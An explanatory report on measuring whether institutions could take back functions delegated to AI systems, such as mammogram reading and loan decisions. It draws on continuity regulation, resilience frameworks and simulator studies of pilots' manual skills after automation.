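# Measuring the reversibility of functions delegated to AI systems

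## What it means to take a function back from an AI system

A *delegated function* is a task or service with a defined output that an AI system now performs in place of people, such as reading a scan or deciding a loan application. Its reversibility is how fully, how quickly and at what cost an institution could have people perform it again. An institution may want to take a function back because the system has developed a fault, its supplier has failed, the law has changed, or the institution has changed its mind. Whether it could do so depends largely on the number and skill of the people who can still do the work. Both can decline unnoticed while the system runs well, but an institution can measure them before it needs to take the function back.

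In European breast cancer screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram, although around 97% of the images turn out normal. In September, the Berlin company Vara (2026) announced a European certificate for software that reports clearly normal examinations without a radiologist. At least one radiologist still reads the rest. Vara does not expect programmes to adopt this mode at once, and The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* pointed out that the company's main published study instead tested radiologists reading with AI support. A Spanish study of 31,301 women came closer to testing the autonomous mode. Elías-Cabot and colleagues compared ordinary double reading with a strategy that classed low-risk mammograms as normal without a radiologist, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*.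 Hospitals have a financial reason to go further. Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) reports that the head of New York's public hospital system told a conference that AI could replace "a great deal of radiologists" if regulation permitted it, but adds that the number of American radiologists has so far grown.

Vara's product includes a monitoring system that tracks each site's equipment, cancer detection rate and recall rate, and returns the site to full radiologist reading when these measures move outside set limits. That return works only if enough radiologists are available. Suppose a site screens 10,000 women a month, which requires 20,000 readings under double reading. If the software closes 6,000 of the examinations on its own and two radiologists read each of the other 4,000, the staff do 8,000 readings. Returning to full reading would add 12,000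 readings a month, raising their workload to two and a half times its current level. By the company's count, more than half of Germany's organised screening programme already uses its software in some mode. If all those sites adopted the autonomous mode, a flaw in a single release could leave many of them needing extra readers from the same small pool of radiologists in the same week.

### The four quantities

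Taking a function back from an AI system means having people perform it again. How hard that would be for the screening site depends on four quantities.

*Retained skill* is how well the people available perform the function without the AI system, measured against a stated standard. For a radiologist reading unaided, the standard might set the share of cancers she must find and the share of healthy women she may wrongly recall. *Manual capacity* is the volume of work that people, tools and procedures could handle without the system. Those 12,000 extra readings need paid hours, workstations and a procedure for assigning second readers that staff still know how to run. *Switching-back cost* is everything the institution spends or loses in moving from AI to human performance, including fees for temporary staff and the screening appointments that the programme cancels in the meantime. *Restoration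 time* runs from the decision to take the function back until people reach and sustain the *minimum service*, the lowest acceptable volume and quality of output while the system is absent.

A department can be short of capacity without being short of skill, and the reverse. One radiology department may have ten excellent readers and enough work for thirty. Another may have thirty readers, twenty of whom qualified after the software arrived and have never read an ordinary day's images without it. The first department lacks capacity, which money can fix fairly quickly if there are radiologists to hire. The second would look safer in a headcount, but it lacks skill, and its readers can't get a year of practice in a week however much the department spends.

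Reversibility is also a matter of degree. For example, a site might be able to restore human reading within a week for women at high risk but need up to a year for everyone else.

### Off-switches, new suppliers and undone actions

Taking a function back from an AI system requires people to resume the work, so it differs from switching the system off, though the two are often confused. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an analysis of the ways AI could lead to catastrophe, devote a section to the argument that people can always turn a computer off. They accept that shutdown is often a practical safeguard, but distinguish stopping a component from stopping the process in which it takes part. If a hospital shuts down a system that reads mammograms, it still needs radiologists available to read them. Some functions can pause until people are ready, but others,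 such as flying an aircraft, cannot. Taking a function back also doesn't require a shutdown, since a hospital could return every reading to its radiologists and leave the software running in the background for comparison.

Changing suppliers also does not make people any more able to perform the function. Some firms have no possible *fallback*, meaning an arrangement for people to continue the function when the system is lost or withdrawn. For these firms, *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a framework for keeping services running through disruption, recommends putting the AI model behind an interface that lets another provider's model replace it. This is sensible protection against a vendor's bankruptcy, but it does not help a hospital whose regulator has decided that a human must read the scans, or one whose old and new suppliers' models fail on the same cases.

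The third confusion is partly about vocabulary, because researchers who study AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by operating software tools) already use "reversibility" to mean something else. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) lists it as a property of a task, meaning whether anyone can undo the task's effects. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) uses that sense to sort single actions into five classes. Among them, R0 covers calls that only read data, R1 requires exact restoration, R2 tolerates a bounded difference, and R4 includes any delivery of content to outsiders, which no backup can recall. Exact restoration requires that someone recorded the prior state in full, that the party responsible can write it back without another person's help, and that no outsider has seen or acted on the change.

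A change is easy to reverse when a saved copy exists, no one else's help is needed, and no outsiders have acted on the change. A delegated function almost always fails all three conditions. A hospital can archive its reading protocols, but it cannot save a copy of a radiologist's skill. Taking the function back consists of getting other people's help. Outsiders will also have acted on the change, since medical schools adjust their training places and patients come to expect a result the next morning. Waghmare and Sufi's file experiments show this last difficulty on a small scale, because restoring a saved copy brought back the original text but erased whatever a colleague had written since.

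An organization's ability to reverse an AI system's outputs is therefore independent of its ability to take back the function. A clinic might be able to correct any AI report within the hour but have nobody left who could write one. A tax office might be unable to recall any letter its system has sent but have staff who could take over the letters tomorrow. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that mix people and AI agents, comes closer to describing the ability to take back a function, since it calls a delegation reversible when the team can reassign the work to people "without friction or stigma". It states this as a principle that every delegation must satisfy, but the amount of friction still has to be measured.

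### Why a right to withdraw is not enough

A hospital that licenses screening software can usually end the licence. Keeping that right is free, but the hospital must pay salaries to remain able to use it. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that an organisation may have both legal authority over a system and physical access to it, yet be unable to intervene because it has no workable alternative. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) notes that a person may likewise stay officially "in the loop" while their practical ability to question the system, or to recover from its failure, changes.

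*The AI Resilience Gap* judges a fallback that exists on paper by whether the institution staffs the manual process, whether those people can still work without the AI, and whether they exercise the process often enough to keep it viable. If the manual process has deteriorated, the framework calls the fallback "fictional". By that test, automatic reversion to radiologist reading only triggers the fallback, which is the radiologists themselves. Vara's announcement does not specify how many radiologists a site must keep. European law will not settle the matter soon either, since The Next Web reports that the EU AI Act's human oversight requirement for such devices applies only from August 2028.

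One objection is that people relearn a lost skill much faster than they first learned it, as psychologists have known since the nineteenth century. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) accept this in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, but reply that the function runs badly during relearning, exactly when somebody needs it. How much this matters depends on the function's *tolerance*, the longest time it may stay below the minimum service. A screening programme that can postpone appointments may be able to tolerate some weeks of relearning, but a pilot whose autopilot has just disconnected must fly the aircraft immediately. The paper presents a theory with testable predictions and gives no relearning times for any particular job, so whether people can relearn quickly enough has to be assessed separately for each function.

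### Where the concern comes from

The worry is older than modern AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) looked at chemical plants, power stations and flight decks, where designers had automated whatever they could and left operators mostly to watch the automatic system and take over when it failed. Bainbridge argued that this arrangement deprives operators of the practice they need to take over. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with few actions and little overshoot, while a novice makes it swing around the target. Physical skills, especially fine timing, decay without use, so a veteran who has spent years monitoring may be a novice again when the system fails. Taking over also requires more skill than an ordinary shift because something has already gone wrong.

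Knowledge also weakens without use. People retrieve quickly what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Manual operators used to come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the state of the process, but an operator called in during an emergency has no time to do this. Bainbridge also noted that the automated plants of 1983 were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later operators could not be expected to have. Her last irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

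Bainbridge's paper is a short argument that draws on earlier studies of operators and includes no experiment of its own. It also assumes that a human operator is still present. Delegation to AI can remove that operator, which makes the risk that new operators never learn the skills more serious than the risk that experienced ones lose them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) extends the argument to AI agents and adds that their users may never build the basic skills they would need to step in. Evidence is beginning to appear in medicine, where one study found that colonoscopists detected fewer growths unaided after some months of routine work with AI. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models Bainbridge's last irony mathematically and finds that a radiology department that wanted to preserve unassisted reading would have to keep more than nine cases in ten free of decisive machine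 input. That figure depends on the model's assumed rates of learning and forgetting. If it is even roughly right, a department that delegates most of its reading is losing its ability to take the reading back.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the concern from the control room to whole societies. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human labour and thought to run. As AI replaces that labour, both kinds of influence weaken. Ordinary competition can drive this without any AI system seizing power, and the loss could become "effectively irreversible". They also argue that firms and workers stop investing in the human ability to do a task once they expect it to be automated. Manual capacity may therefore start to fall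 before the AI system arrives, in which case an institution that first measures it on the day of delegation will miss part of the decline.

Kulveit and colleagues call for metrics and outline some. For the economy, they suggest measuring AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. Their cultural measures include how much widely consumed content people still create. Their political measures include the complexity of legislation, as a proxy for whether citizens can understand it. They leave open where the tipping points lie and how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence.

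Nearly all of these indicators measure how much has passed to AI without measuring how much people could take back. Two countries might have the same AI share of GDP, but one might have trained staff who rehearse running its payment system and hospitals by hand, while the other has none. Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on irreversibility, and the two countries are near opposite extremes in that respect. Measuring single functions will not settle whether a whole society could recover its influence, since functions depend on one another and people may not want them back. But it does test one step in the argument that people otherwise assert or deny without evidence.

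Sienicki and Sienicki ask the question most directly: whether delegation "remains reversible in practice", even if people retain a nominal right to withdraw. They describe society's capacity to intervene in a dangerous AI process in terms of six components, including how much important functions depend on the system and how much independent fallback capacity exists, but they don't provide a scale for measuring either of these two.

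### Who needs the measurement

The institution that deploys the system is the first to need a measurement of reversibility, because it decides each year whether to keep paying for people it seldom uses. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) argues that a hospital or public agency preserves human capacity only if it treats that capacity as part of the system it maintains. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* grants that people can delegate some functions with little consequence. If measurement identifies those functions, a department can stop paying to keep them recoverable.

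To judge whether withdrawing an AI system was worthwhile, regulators need to know how well the human fallback performs and what it costs. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) shows why with some algebra. Suppose a deteriorated system fails at a rate *p*₁ per task, while the fallback fails at a lower rate *p*_f but costs an extra *f* per task, measured in units of the harm from one failure. Over *T* tasks, withdrawing the system prevents (*p*₁ − *p*_f)*T* failures and adds *fT* in cost, so withdrawal is the worse choice whenever *f* exceeds *p*₁ − *p*_f. For example, if the system fails in 3% of cases, people fail in 1%, and each failure does €10,000 of harm, the fallback is worth at most an extra €200 per task. A regulator who counts only incidents will see an improvement after every withdrawal, even if the fallback cost more than the harm it prevented.

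The size of a business interruption insurance claim depends on how long the interruption lasts, so restoration time is a direct input to the premium. Catastrophe modelers need numbers for variables such as the two that Sienicki and Sienicki leave without a scale.

Several groups proposed scoring instruments in 2026 and have demonstrated them mainly on their own examples. *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026) scores a role's manual fallback, its tolerance for downtime and the cost of reversal. The AI lab of the bank Santander set the weights by internal consensus, and the paper applies the scoring to stylised profiles of representative internal roles. These profiles cannot show whether a role with a good score would be easier to take back from an AI system than a role with a poor one.

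## Defining the function, the service standard and the reason for taking it back

Before an institution tests whether it could take a function back from an AI system, it has to define the function, the standard of service, the deadline and the reason for taking it back. For example, a hospital could test whether its radiologists could themselves read 10,000 women's mammograms a month, find a stated share of the cancers and reach that level within three weeks of a regulator's order. Taking back "the AI" would be too vague to test. The institution needs a separate definition for each function, and its choices in writing one can change the result from reversible to not reversible.

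### Listing what AI systems now do

Measuring reversibility starts with a register of delegated functions. In *The AI Resilience Gap*, Jonathan Shelby of the University of Oxford asks firms to list, service by service, every AI component they rely on, whether they built it, rent it from a model provider or received it inside a purchased product. Firms easily miss components inside purchased products, because a supplier may add a model to a claims-handling package in an ordinary update without telling the people who keep the register. Purchase records will not show this change, so someone has to follow the work and ask at each step who or what now produces the output.

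UK financial firms already have to do something similar. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, expects them to map the people, processes, technology, facilities and information behind each important service, including anything a third party provides. The Financial Conduct Authority oversees how firms treat their customers, and its *SYSC 15A Operational resilience* requires firms to review their maps every year and after any material change. But if a firm doesn't know that its supplier has replaced a set of rules with a model, it will not recognise that a material change has occurred.

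In *HAIF*, Marc Bara proposes a more detailed register, which a team keeps for its own tasks. It records what the team has delegated, with how much autonomy, for what reason and with what results, and any delegation missing from it counts as a violation. In Bara's illustrative scenario, a developer admits committing an AI-generated configuration file without review. The file was correct, so no error would have exposed the omission. Bara accepts that such a register fits some work badly. A consultant who develops a strategy over forty turns of conversation with an AI system has not delegated a separate piece of work. The team can still enter the strategy in the register as the output and assess whether she could produce one of the same quality alone.

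Each entry needs to state how much work the function handles and how well it must be done. For example, "Sorts 2,000 motor claims a day by urgency and sends fewer than 1 in 100 urgent claims to the slow queue" gives the people who might take the function back a specific task to attempt, whereas "Claims triage" is too vague to test.

### Task, job or whole service

The international business continuity standard, ISO's *Security and resilience* (2019), defines an activity as a "set of one or more tasks with a defined output". This definition doesn't specify how large an activity should be, and the size chosen can determine the result of a reversibility measurement.

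Suppose a lender receives 1,000 loan applications a day. An AI system checks the documents, assesses whether the applicant can afford the loan and writes the decision. The lender still has 20 underwriters, who each work eight hours a day, or 9,600 minutes in total. By hand, the three tasks take 10, 20 and 10 minutes. If the lender tests each task separately, it will find that its underwriters could check documents for 960 applications a day, assess 480 or write 960 decisions, which is 96%, 48% and 96% of the daily volume. But the same people would have to do all three tasks, which take 40 minutes per application, so they could decide only 240 applications a day, or 24%. If the lender looks only at whole jobs, it will appear to have delegated nothing, because it still employs underwriters.

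A function can also be defined too broadly. If the lender assesses "mortgages" as one function, it might report that staff could resume most of the work and overlook that none of them can value a property. The PRA distinguishes a service, which delivers a specific outcome to an identifiable user outside the firm, from a business line such as mortgages, which is a collection of services. The FCA likewise tells firms to treat each distinct service separately.

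The PRA asks firms to trace the chain of activities that leads to a service's outcome. In its example of trade execution, if a trade needs clearance from the risk department, that clearance is part of the service even though no customer sees it. If an AI system performs the clearance and fails, trading stops no matter how many traders the firm employs. An institution therefore does best to judge reversibility for the whole service and use the list of tasks to identify which one limits it.

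### Which level counts as restored

People who take a function back from an AI system could aim for the level of service before AI, the current level with AI, or the minimum service. Suppose a screening programme found 6 cancers per 1,000 women before it used AI and now finds 7, and the minimum is 5. If its radiologists go back to reading scans without AI and find 5.5, they have restored 92% of the former level and 79% of the current one, and they are above the minimum.

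Comparison with the former level shows how much ability the institution has lost, while comparison with the present level shows what patients would lose. If these radiologists had kept all their skill and found 6 cancers, they would have fully restored the former service, but the programme would still miss a cancer it now detects in one woman in every thousand. Calling a function "fully reversible" therefore means little without stating the standard. Requiring the AI system's level in every case would be unhelpful, since any function that AI performs better than people would count as irreversible by definition. The minimum service is the most useful pass mark, provided that the institution also reports the gap to the present level.

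The former level can also be too low a standard when volume has grown. If a translation office handled 500 pages a month before AI and now handles 20,000, staff who restored the old volume would cover only 2.5% of the current work.

Business continuity planners call the minimum service the "minimum business continuity objective", a term found in the glossary of Mid Sussex District Council, an English local authority. The minimum depends heavily on who decides what is acceptable. ISO's *Security and resilience* (2021), a guide to analysing the effects of disruption, warns that some staff commonly overstate their requirements and others understate them. It recommends that one person check their answers for consistency and that top management approve the results. Delegation to AI adds another reason to check, because a manager who hopes to save on salaries benefits from a low minimum.

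The minimum also has to hold on the busiest days. The FCA tells firms to allow for peak demand, and a tax office likewise should not base its minimum on a quiet week in June. The minimum should cover quality as well as volume. The PRA notes that continuing a service can do more harm than suspending it, for instance when a firm cannot rely on the underlying data. If unpractised staff would wrongly refuse half of all benefit claims, they should not start until they are more accurate.

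### Impact tolerances and recovery time objectives

In UK financial regulation, the limit on how long a function may stay below its minimum is called the *impact tolerance*, which the FCA (2021) defines as "the maximum tolerable level of disruption to an important business service". A firm must express it as a length of time and may add other measures. It marks the point at which further disruption could cause intolerable harm to clients or endanger the financial system. The PRA's version concerns the firm's safety and soundness, the protection of insurance policyholders and, for some firms, financial stability, so one service can have two tolerances. In the PRA's example, a firm that holds securities for asset managers judges that six hours of disruption could harm customers and that eight could threaten the firm.

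To find the limit, a firm can imagine the service unavailable for a given period, judge the damage, and lengthen the period until the damage becomes unacceptable. It can also combine time with volume, for example by requiring that a service not run below a certain percentage of normal capacity for more than a day. Such a limit comes close to setting both a minimum service and a tolerance. The PRA also tells firms to assume that the disruption will happen and to ignore its cause and probability. This suits delegated functions because a bank can judge how long its customers could wait for payments, even though nobody can say how likely a ban on a particular use of AI is. Since March 2025, firms have had to be able to stay within their tolerances during severe but plausible disruptions.

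A *recovery time objective* is a target set below such a limit. NIST, the American standards institute, distinguishes the two in its contingency planning guide for federal computer systems. The maximum tolerable downtime is the total time an organisation will accept being without a process. In NIST's example, which uses illustrative times, an office can go 72 hours without processing invoices but only 30 without preparing a report. The recovery time objective is the longest a system resource, such as a server, can be unavailable before the effects on other resources and processes become unacceptable. It must keep the outage within the maximum tolerable downtime.

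Neither figure measures what people can do. A bank may meet a four-hour objective by restarting its AI model or switching to a copy in another data centre, without learning whether its staff can do the work. ISO also applies recovery time objectives to activities, so an institution could write one for human performance, but it would still be a target. Restoration time is the time the institution actually takes, which it can measure only in a drill or a real event.

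Tolerance is measured from the moment the service falls below the minimum, whereas restoration time is measured from the decision to take the function back. If *d* is the delay before that decision, *r* the restoration time and *T* the tolerance, the institution stays within tolerance only when *d* + *r* ≤ *T*. With a tolerance of 24 hours and a restoration time of 18 hours, managers have six hours to notice the problem and decide to take the function back. In a planned withdrawal, the AI system can keep working until people are ready, so even a restoration time of nine months need not put the service below its minimum.

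### Five reasons for taking a function back

The reason for taking a function back determines how much warning the institution has, whether it can use AI during the change and how long people must keep performing the function. These conditions determine which of the four quantities matters most.

| Scenario | Quantity that matters most | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Outage of hours or days | Restoration time | There is no time to hire or train, and a few days of overtime cost little compared with a breach of tolerance |
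| Planned withdrawal over months | Switching-back cost | The AI system covers the work while the institution recruits and retrains |
| Permanent ban | Manual capacity | Overtime and borrowed staff can fill a gap for weeks but not for years |
| Loss of all AI suppliers at once | Manual capacity | Other institutions need the same people, and no replacement model exists |
| System still runs but is no longer trusted | Retained skill | People must recognise wrong outputs and produce right ones |

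This ranking is a starting point. A ban that takes effect overnight begins like an outage, so restoration time matters most until the initial emergency is over.

Continuity plans will not cover all five. ISO defines a disruption as an incident that causes an "unplanned, negative deviation" from expected delivery, which excludes a planned withdrawal and probably a ban with long notice. The FCA's list of scenarios for firms to consider includes the loss of a third party's service, reduced technology, corrupted data, trouble at other firms and the absence of key people. An institution can combine these, for example by testing an AI outage in a week when its two most experienced underwriters are away. The PRA suggests making tests harder in this way, by removing more resources or removing them for longer, and wants firms to include scenarios in which they expect to exceed their tolerance. A bank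 could learn from such tests that it can survive three days without AI but not ten.

When every supplier fails at once, an institution can overestimate how many staff it could call on. If two hospitals each rely on the same agency for ten temporary radiologists, both may count all ten, even though the agency has only ten for the two of them. The problem can also arise inside one institution. Shelby describes a firm that uses a single model provider for customer service, internal tools and the analysis of new customers' documents. Even if no single use is critical, all of them would need people in the same week if the provider failed.

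A system that people no longer trust is harder to plan for because nothing visibly stops. Shelby gives the example of a lender that expands into a new group of customers. Its model scores every application on time and every availability indicator stays green, but the scores fit the new applicants less and less well. Somebody has to notice the problem, and staff who have stopped assessing applications themselves are poorly placed to do so. Once they do notice, they may have to go back over months of past decisions while handling new ones.

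### Shelby's AI Resilience Framework

Shelby proposes extending impact tolerances to cover correctness as well as availability. A firm would watch for changes in the data its model receives, regularly test the model on cases with known answers and decide in advance what error rate triggers the fallback. The PRA already considers a service that keeps running with insufficient integrity to be outside its tolerance, so the gap in outage-based resilience rules is narrower than Shelby suggests. But the PRA does not specify how wrong a model may be, and a firm needs a numerical limit. Shelby concedes that monitoring is much harder when the model belongs to an outside provider, which may change it without notice.

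The AI Resilience Framework's core classification rates each of a firm's AI dependencies by its criticality, meaning how badly its failure would damage an important service, and then by how the service could continue without it. A dependency is *substitutable* if the firm could adopt another model or provider with acceptable effort and delay. It is *degradable* if the service could stay within its tolerance by falling back on a reduced path or one without AI, such as a manual process or a fixed set of rules. It is *irreducible* if no workable fallback exists.

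Dependencies fall into four tiers. Tier 1 dependencies are critical and irreducible, and they need the board's attention, exit planning and engineering work to move them out of the tier. Tier 2 dependencies are critical but degradable or substitutable, and the firm should rehearse the fallback. Tier 3 dependencies are irreducible but not critical, so the firm contains them and checks that their role doesn't grow. Tier 4 dependencies are substitutable and of low criticality, and they need only ordinary monitoring.

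Shelby applies this to a bank that replaces the rules engine in its transaction monitoring with a machine-learning model. If the bank has dismantled the old engine and has no other way to monitor transactions without AI, the dependency falls in Tier 1. The bank must then either accept that exposure openly or pay to reduce it, perhaps by maintaining a set of fallback rules. Such rules would move the dependency to Tier 2, but they would not by themselves put people back in charge of the work. Software sorted the payments before the bank adopted the model, and no large bank could have staff inspect every one. The bank would have to define taking the function back more narrowly, for instance as having analysts investigate a stated number of alerts a day from the fallback rules.

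A dependency can change tier without any change to the technology. For example, a firm's AI assistant answers customers' first questions, and a staffed contact centre could take over this work, so the dependency belongs in Tier 2. If the firm then cuts the centre's staff because the assistant works well, the dependency moves towards Tier 1 while the firm's register still lists it as Tier 2.

Shelby demonstrates the qualitative framework on stylised cases and suggests, as a next step, a numerical score for the effort and time of substitution. The larger difficulty for measuring reversibility is that "substitutable" includes replacing one AI system with another. Suppose two banks have delegated the screening of new customers. The first has contracts with two AI suppliers but no analysts who could do the screening, while the second has one supplier and a trained team. If the screening is critical,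 both belong in Tier 2, although only the second bank could take the function back. A register meant to support decisions about taking functions back therefore needs a separate entry for the share of the minimum service that people could deliver without any AI supplier.

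## Testing how well people perform without the system

How much of the minimum service people could deliver depends partly on how well they work without the AI system. The institution cannot learn this from records of their work with the system, so it has to hold an *AI-off drill*, in which staff run the function without the system while someone records their performance. The best models for designing a drill come from aviation, where researchers have for decades tested pilots in simulators with the automation switched off.

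Studies of how pilots' skills decline concern earlier automation, mainly autopilots and navigation computers that follow a route the crew has programmed. Pilots also stay in the cockpit and are supposed to supervise, whereas a radiologist never sees a scan that screening software closes on its own. An institution therefore can't apply the studies' rates of decline to AI, but it can copy their methods.

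### Designing the test

A skill usually consists of several smaller ones, and people may keep one while losing another. A radiologist reading a mammogram has to spot a suspicious area, compare it with the woman's earlier images, decide whether to recall her, and notice when an image is too poor to judge. Each needs its own score, because an overall score mostly reflects the frequent, easy work. For example, if six women in every 1,000 have cancer, a reader who called every image normal would be right 99.4% of the time.

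The tester then removes the AI system, along with any help it gives indirectly. Hiding the software's marks on the image is not enough if the software has also sorted the scans to put the suspicious ones first.

The test should use work like that which staff would face if they took the function back, including rare and abnormal cases. If about 6 in 1,000 women screened have cancer, the scans of 500 randomly chosen women will contain about three cancers, far too few to estimate what share a reader finds. The tester can add archived scans of women the hospital knows had cancer. Readers who notice the extra cancers may recall more women than they normally would, so it makes sense to count unnecessary recalls on a separate batch with no added cancers. The test should also include cases that the AI system handles badly, because its failure on them might be the reason for taking the function back.

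The hospital draws participants at random from everyone it would rely on and tests them on the shifts they would actually work. It sets the pass mark beforehand, based on the minimum service, because a mark chosen afterwards tends to match whatever the staff scored. The test measures the staff's current level of skill, so it doesn't need the before-and-after comparison that the colonoscopy study used to look for a loss. A hospital that must resume reading next month needs to know whether its staff are good enough, whatever the cause of any shortfall.

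### Sixteen pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested pilots' hand-eye and cognitive flying skills separately. Sixteen working Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines, with an average of nearly 18,000 flying hours, each spent about five hours in a simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. The researchers chose Memphis as the airport because most of the pilots had never flown there. A second pilot, instructed by the researchers, carried out any routine task the participant delegated but gave no advice and pointed out no problems.

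For the hand-eye skills, participants flew with the autopilot on, by hand while following the flight director (a display of the control movements needed), and by hand from the basic instruments alone. On the arrival, they strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude in 1 of 48 assignments with the autopilot and in 5 of 48 in each manual condition, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both aids off, so their hand-flying had held up well with little practice.

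Unexpectedly, pilots missed 12 of 32 speed assignments when they used the flight director and automatic throttle during a missed approach, in which they break off a landing and climb away, but only 2 of 32 when they used the basic instruments. The arrival showed a weaker version of this pattern. There, the researchers suspected a problem with the automatic throttle, or with the pilots' understanding of it, when it ran without the autopilot. Working with some of the automation can evidently be harder than working with none, so an institution should test the exact arrangement that would remain after a system is withdrawn.

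To test navigation, the researchers took away the flight management computer, which holds the route, tracks the aircraft's position and switches to each new leg automatically. The pilots had to navigate by radio beacons, which all 16 had learned to do in training but none still practised. Fifteen tuned the beacon correctly and 15 flew to it, but most of the errors came later. Four pilots never set the final approach course printed on their chart, and they passed two nautical miles or more to the east of the missed approach point, where a pilot who cannot land must climb away. Another three announced that point at least three miles too early or too late, so 7 of the 16 misjudged it. Six failed to fly the published heading afterwards, and three descended below the permitted minimum. Four failed to descend to an altitude they had read aloud from the chart. Only one pilot completed the exercise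 without any of these errors.

These pilots could still operate the equipment, but they lost track of where they were and what had to happen next, which the computer normally monitors for them. Fifteen of the 16 would have passed a test of beacon tuning alone.

The researchers also introduced three instrument failures after secretly disabling the system that warns of them.

| Instrument failure | Pilots who remarked on it | Cross-checked other instruments | Diagnosed it | Consequence |
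|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagging altimeter | 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 left their assigned altitude |
| Skewed heading indicator | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 left their assigned heading |
| False airspeed on every display | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

Nearly all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but this did little to prevent the consequences. All five pilots who didn't check another altimeter left their altitude. When the airspeed reading was false, 14 pilots lowered the nose at the first stall warning, but only five added thrust. Half the group set off the warning between 4 and 13 times.

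About every two minutes, except during the failures, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task, the flight more generally or something else. They said they were thinking about something else 20% of the time on autopilot and 7% of the time when they flew by hand from the basic instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56, which accounts for about 30% of the variation between pilots) and had more stall warnings (a correlation of 0.76). Mind wandering did not correlate significantly with hand-flying errors.

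Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who stop following the flight while the computer is flying lose the skills they would need to take over from it. Their data fit this, but they measured wandering thoughts and errors in the same session, so poor navigation skills might instead have made it harder for pilots to follow what the computer was doing. If they are right, two radiologists who have used an AI system for the same number of years could differ greatly in skill, depending on whether they form their own opinion of each scan before looking at the software's output.

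The second pilot stayed silent, so the results look worse than they would on a real flight, where a colleague might have caught some of the errors. This setup suits a test of individual skill, but a hospital whose radiologists normally consult each other would want to test them both alone and together.

### Manual and cognitive skills

An experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, published in a journal in 1971 and often cited as evidence about pilots, found a similar division. The participants were 26 undergraduates, according to the summary of the original 1960 report in *Degradation of Learned Skills* (Gardlin and Sitterley, 1972). They took four hours of classes, flew either five or ten 50-minute sessions in a ground trainer, and then did no flying for four months.

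The experimenters measured the loss on procedures, such as working through a checklist, as the increase in errors divided by the number of errors possible. The loss was 16.5% for students who had flown ten sessions and 20.1% for those who had flown five. Losses were largest on steps that students performed while not controlling the aircraft, at 20.9% and 28.2% respectively. Control of the aircraft deteriorated less. In the group with more training, only airspeed control was significantly worse, and students in both groups regained their former level of control within two to four sessions. The extra training did not clearly reduce the loss, but the students who had it performed better before and after the break.

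*The Doing* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on skill retention, describes a later experiment by Sitterley and Berge with simulated spacecraft. Continuous control declined only moderately until three months had passed without practice, but performance on procedures had already fallen sharply after one month.

Gardlin and Sitterley attribute the difference in how well manual and mental skills last mostly to how the tasks are organised, and they reject the idea that there are two kinds of task. In steering, each moment leads into the next, while a typical procedure has fewer patterns in space or time to help people remember it. On this view, a loan officer might retain a mental task whose steps follow naturally from one another and forget a simple one with an arbitrary order. An institution can use the manual-mental distinction to decide what to test first, but it still has to test each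 component.

Some cognitive skills also seem more vulnerable to disuse than others. *Cognitive Skill Degradation*, a US government-funded project that ended in 2024, compared eight airline pilots who were flying regularly with eight who had been away for 6 to 12 months and eight who had been away for 12 to 24 months. Gathering information, combining it and making estimates appeared more vulnerable than predicting, planning and communicating. The findings are tentative because each group had only eight pilots, and the researchers add that time away did not explain all of the decline.

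The finding that pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact offers limited reassurance about AI, because reading scans and deciding loans consist largely of gathering and weighing information, which is where the pilots struggled. Casner and colleagues also warn that their findings assume thorough initial training and may not hold if airlines reduce it. All their pilots had learned to fly and navigate without the automation, whereas a radiologist who trained with the software from the first day may never have had the skill being tested.

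### Random selection and recent practice

Casner's pilots volunteered, which may have inflated the results. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014), in *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, argue that volunteers tend to be the more skilled pilots. They therefore had a major European airline draw names at random and put the test on the duty roster. Participants arrived in uniform and flew at night, at an hour when many of them would be landing after a long flight. They tested 27 long-haul captains and 30 short-haul first officers.

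Each pilot approached Munich and had to abandon the first landing attempt. A scripted fault then disabled the autopilot and flight director, so the pilot had to fly by hand along two radio beams, one marking the line of the runway and the other the angle of descent. To pass, pilots had to stay within the licensing limit, which is one dot of deviation on the cockpit display at any moment. Nine of the 57 pilots exceeded it: seven of the captains (26%) and two of the first officers (7%).

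The captains averaged about 15,000 flying hours and the first officers about 3,400. But the captains had averaged only 3.4 landings in the previous 30 days, compared with 16.6 for the first officers. A manager who chose people for a manual fallback by seniority would have chosen the weaker group.

That comparison cannot separate the effect of practice from that of age or rank. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) filled in the missing combinations by testing 126 randomly selected pilots, including short-haul captains and long-haul first officers. The best predictor of performance was whether a pilot flew short or long routes. They concluded that recent practice predicts performance significantly better than total flying experience or time since flight school.

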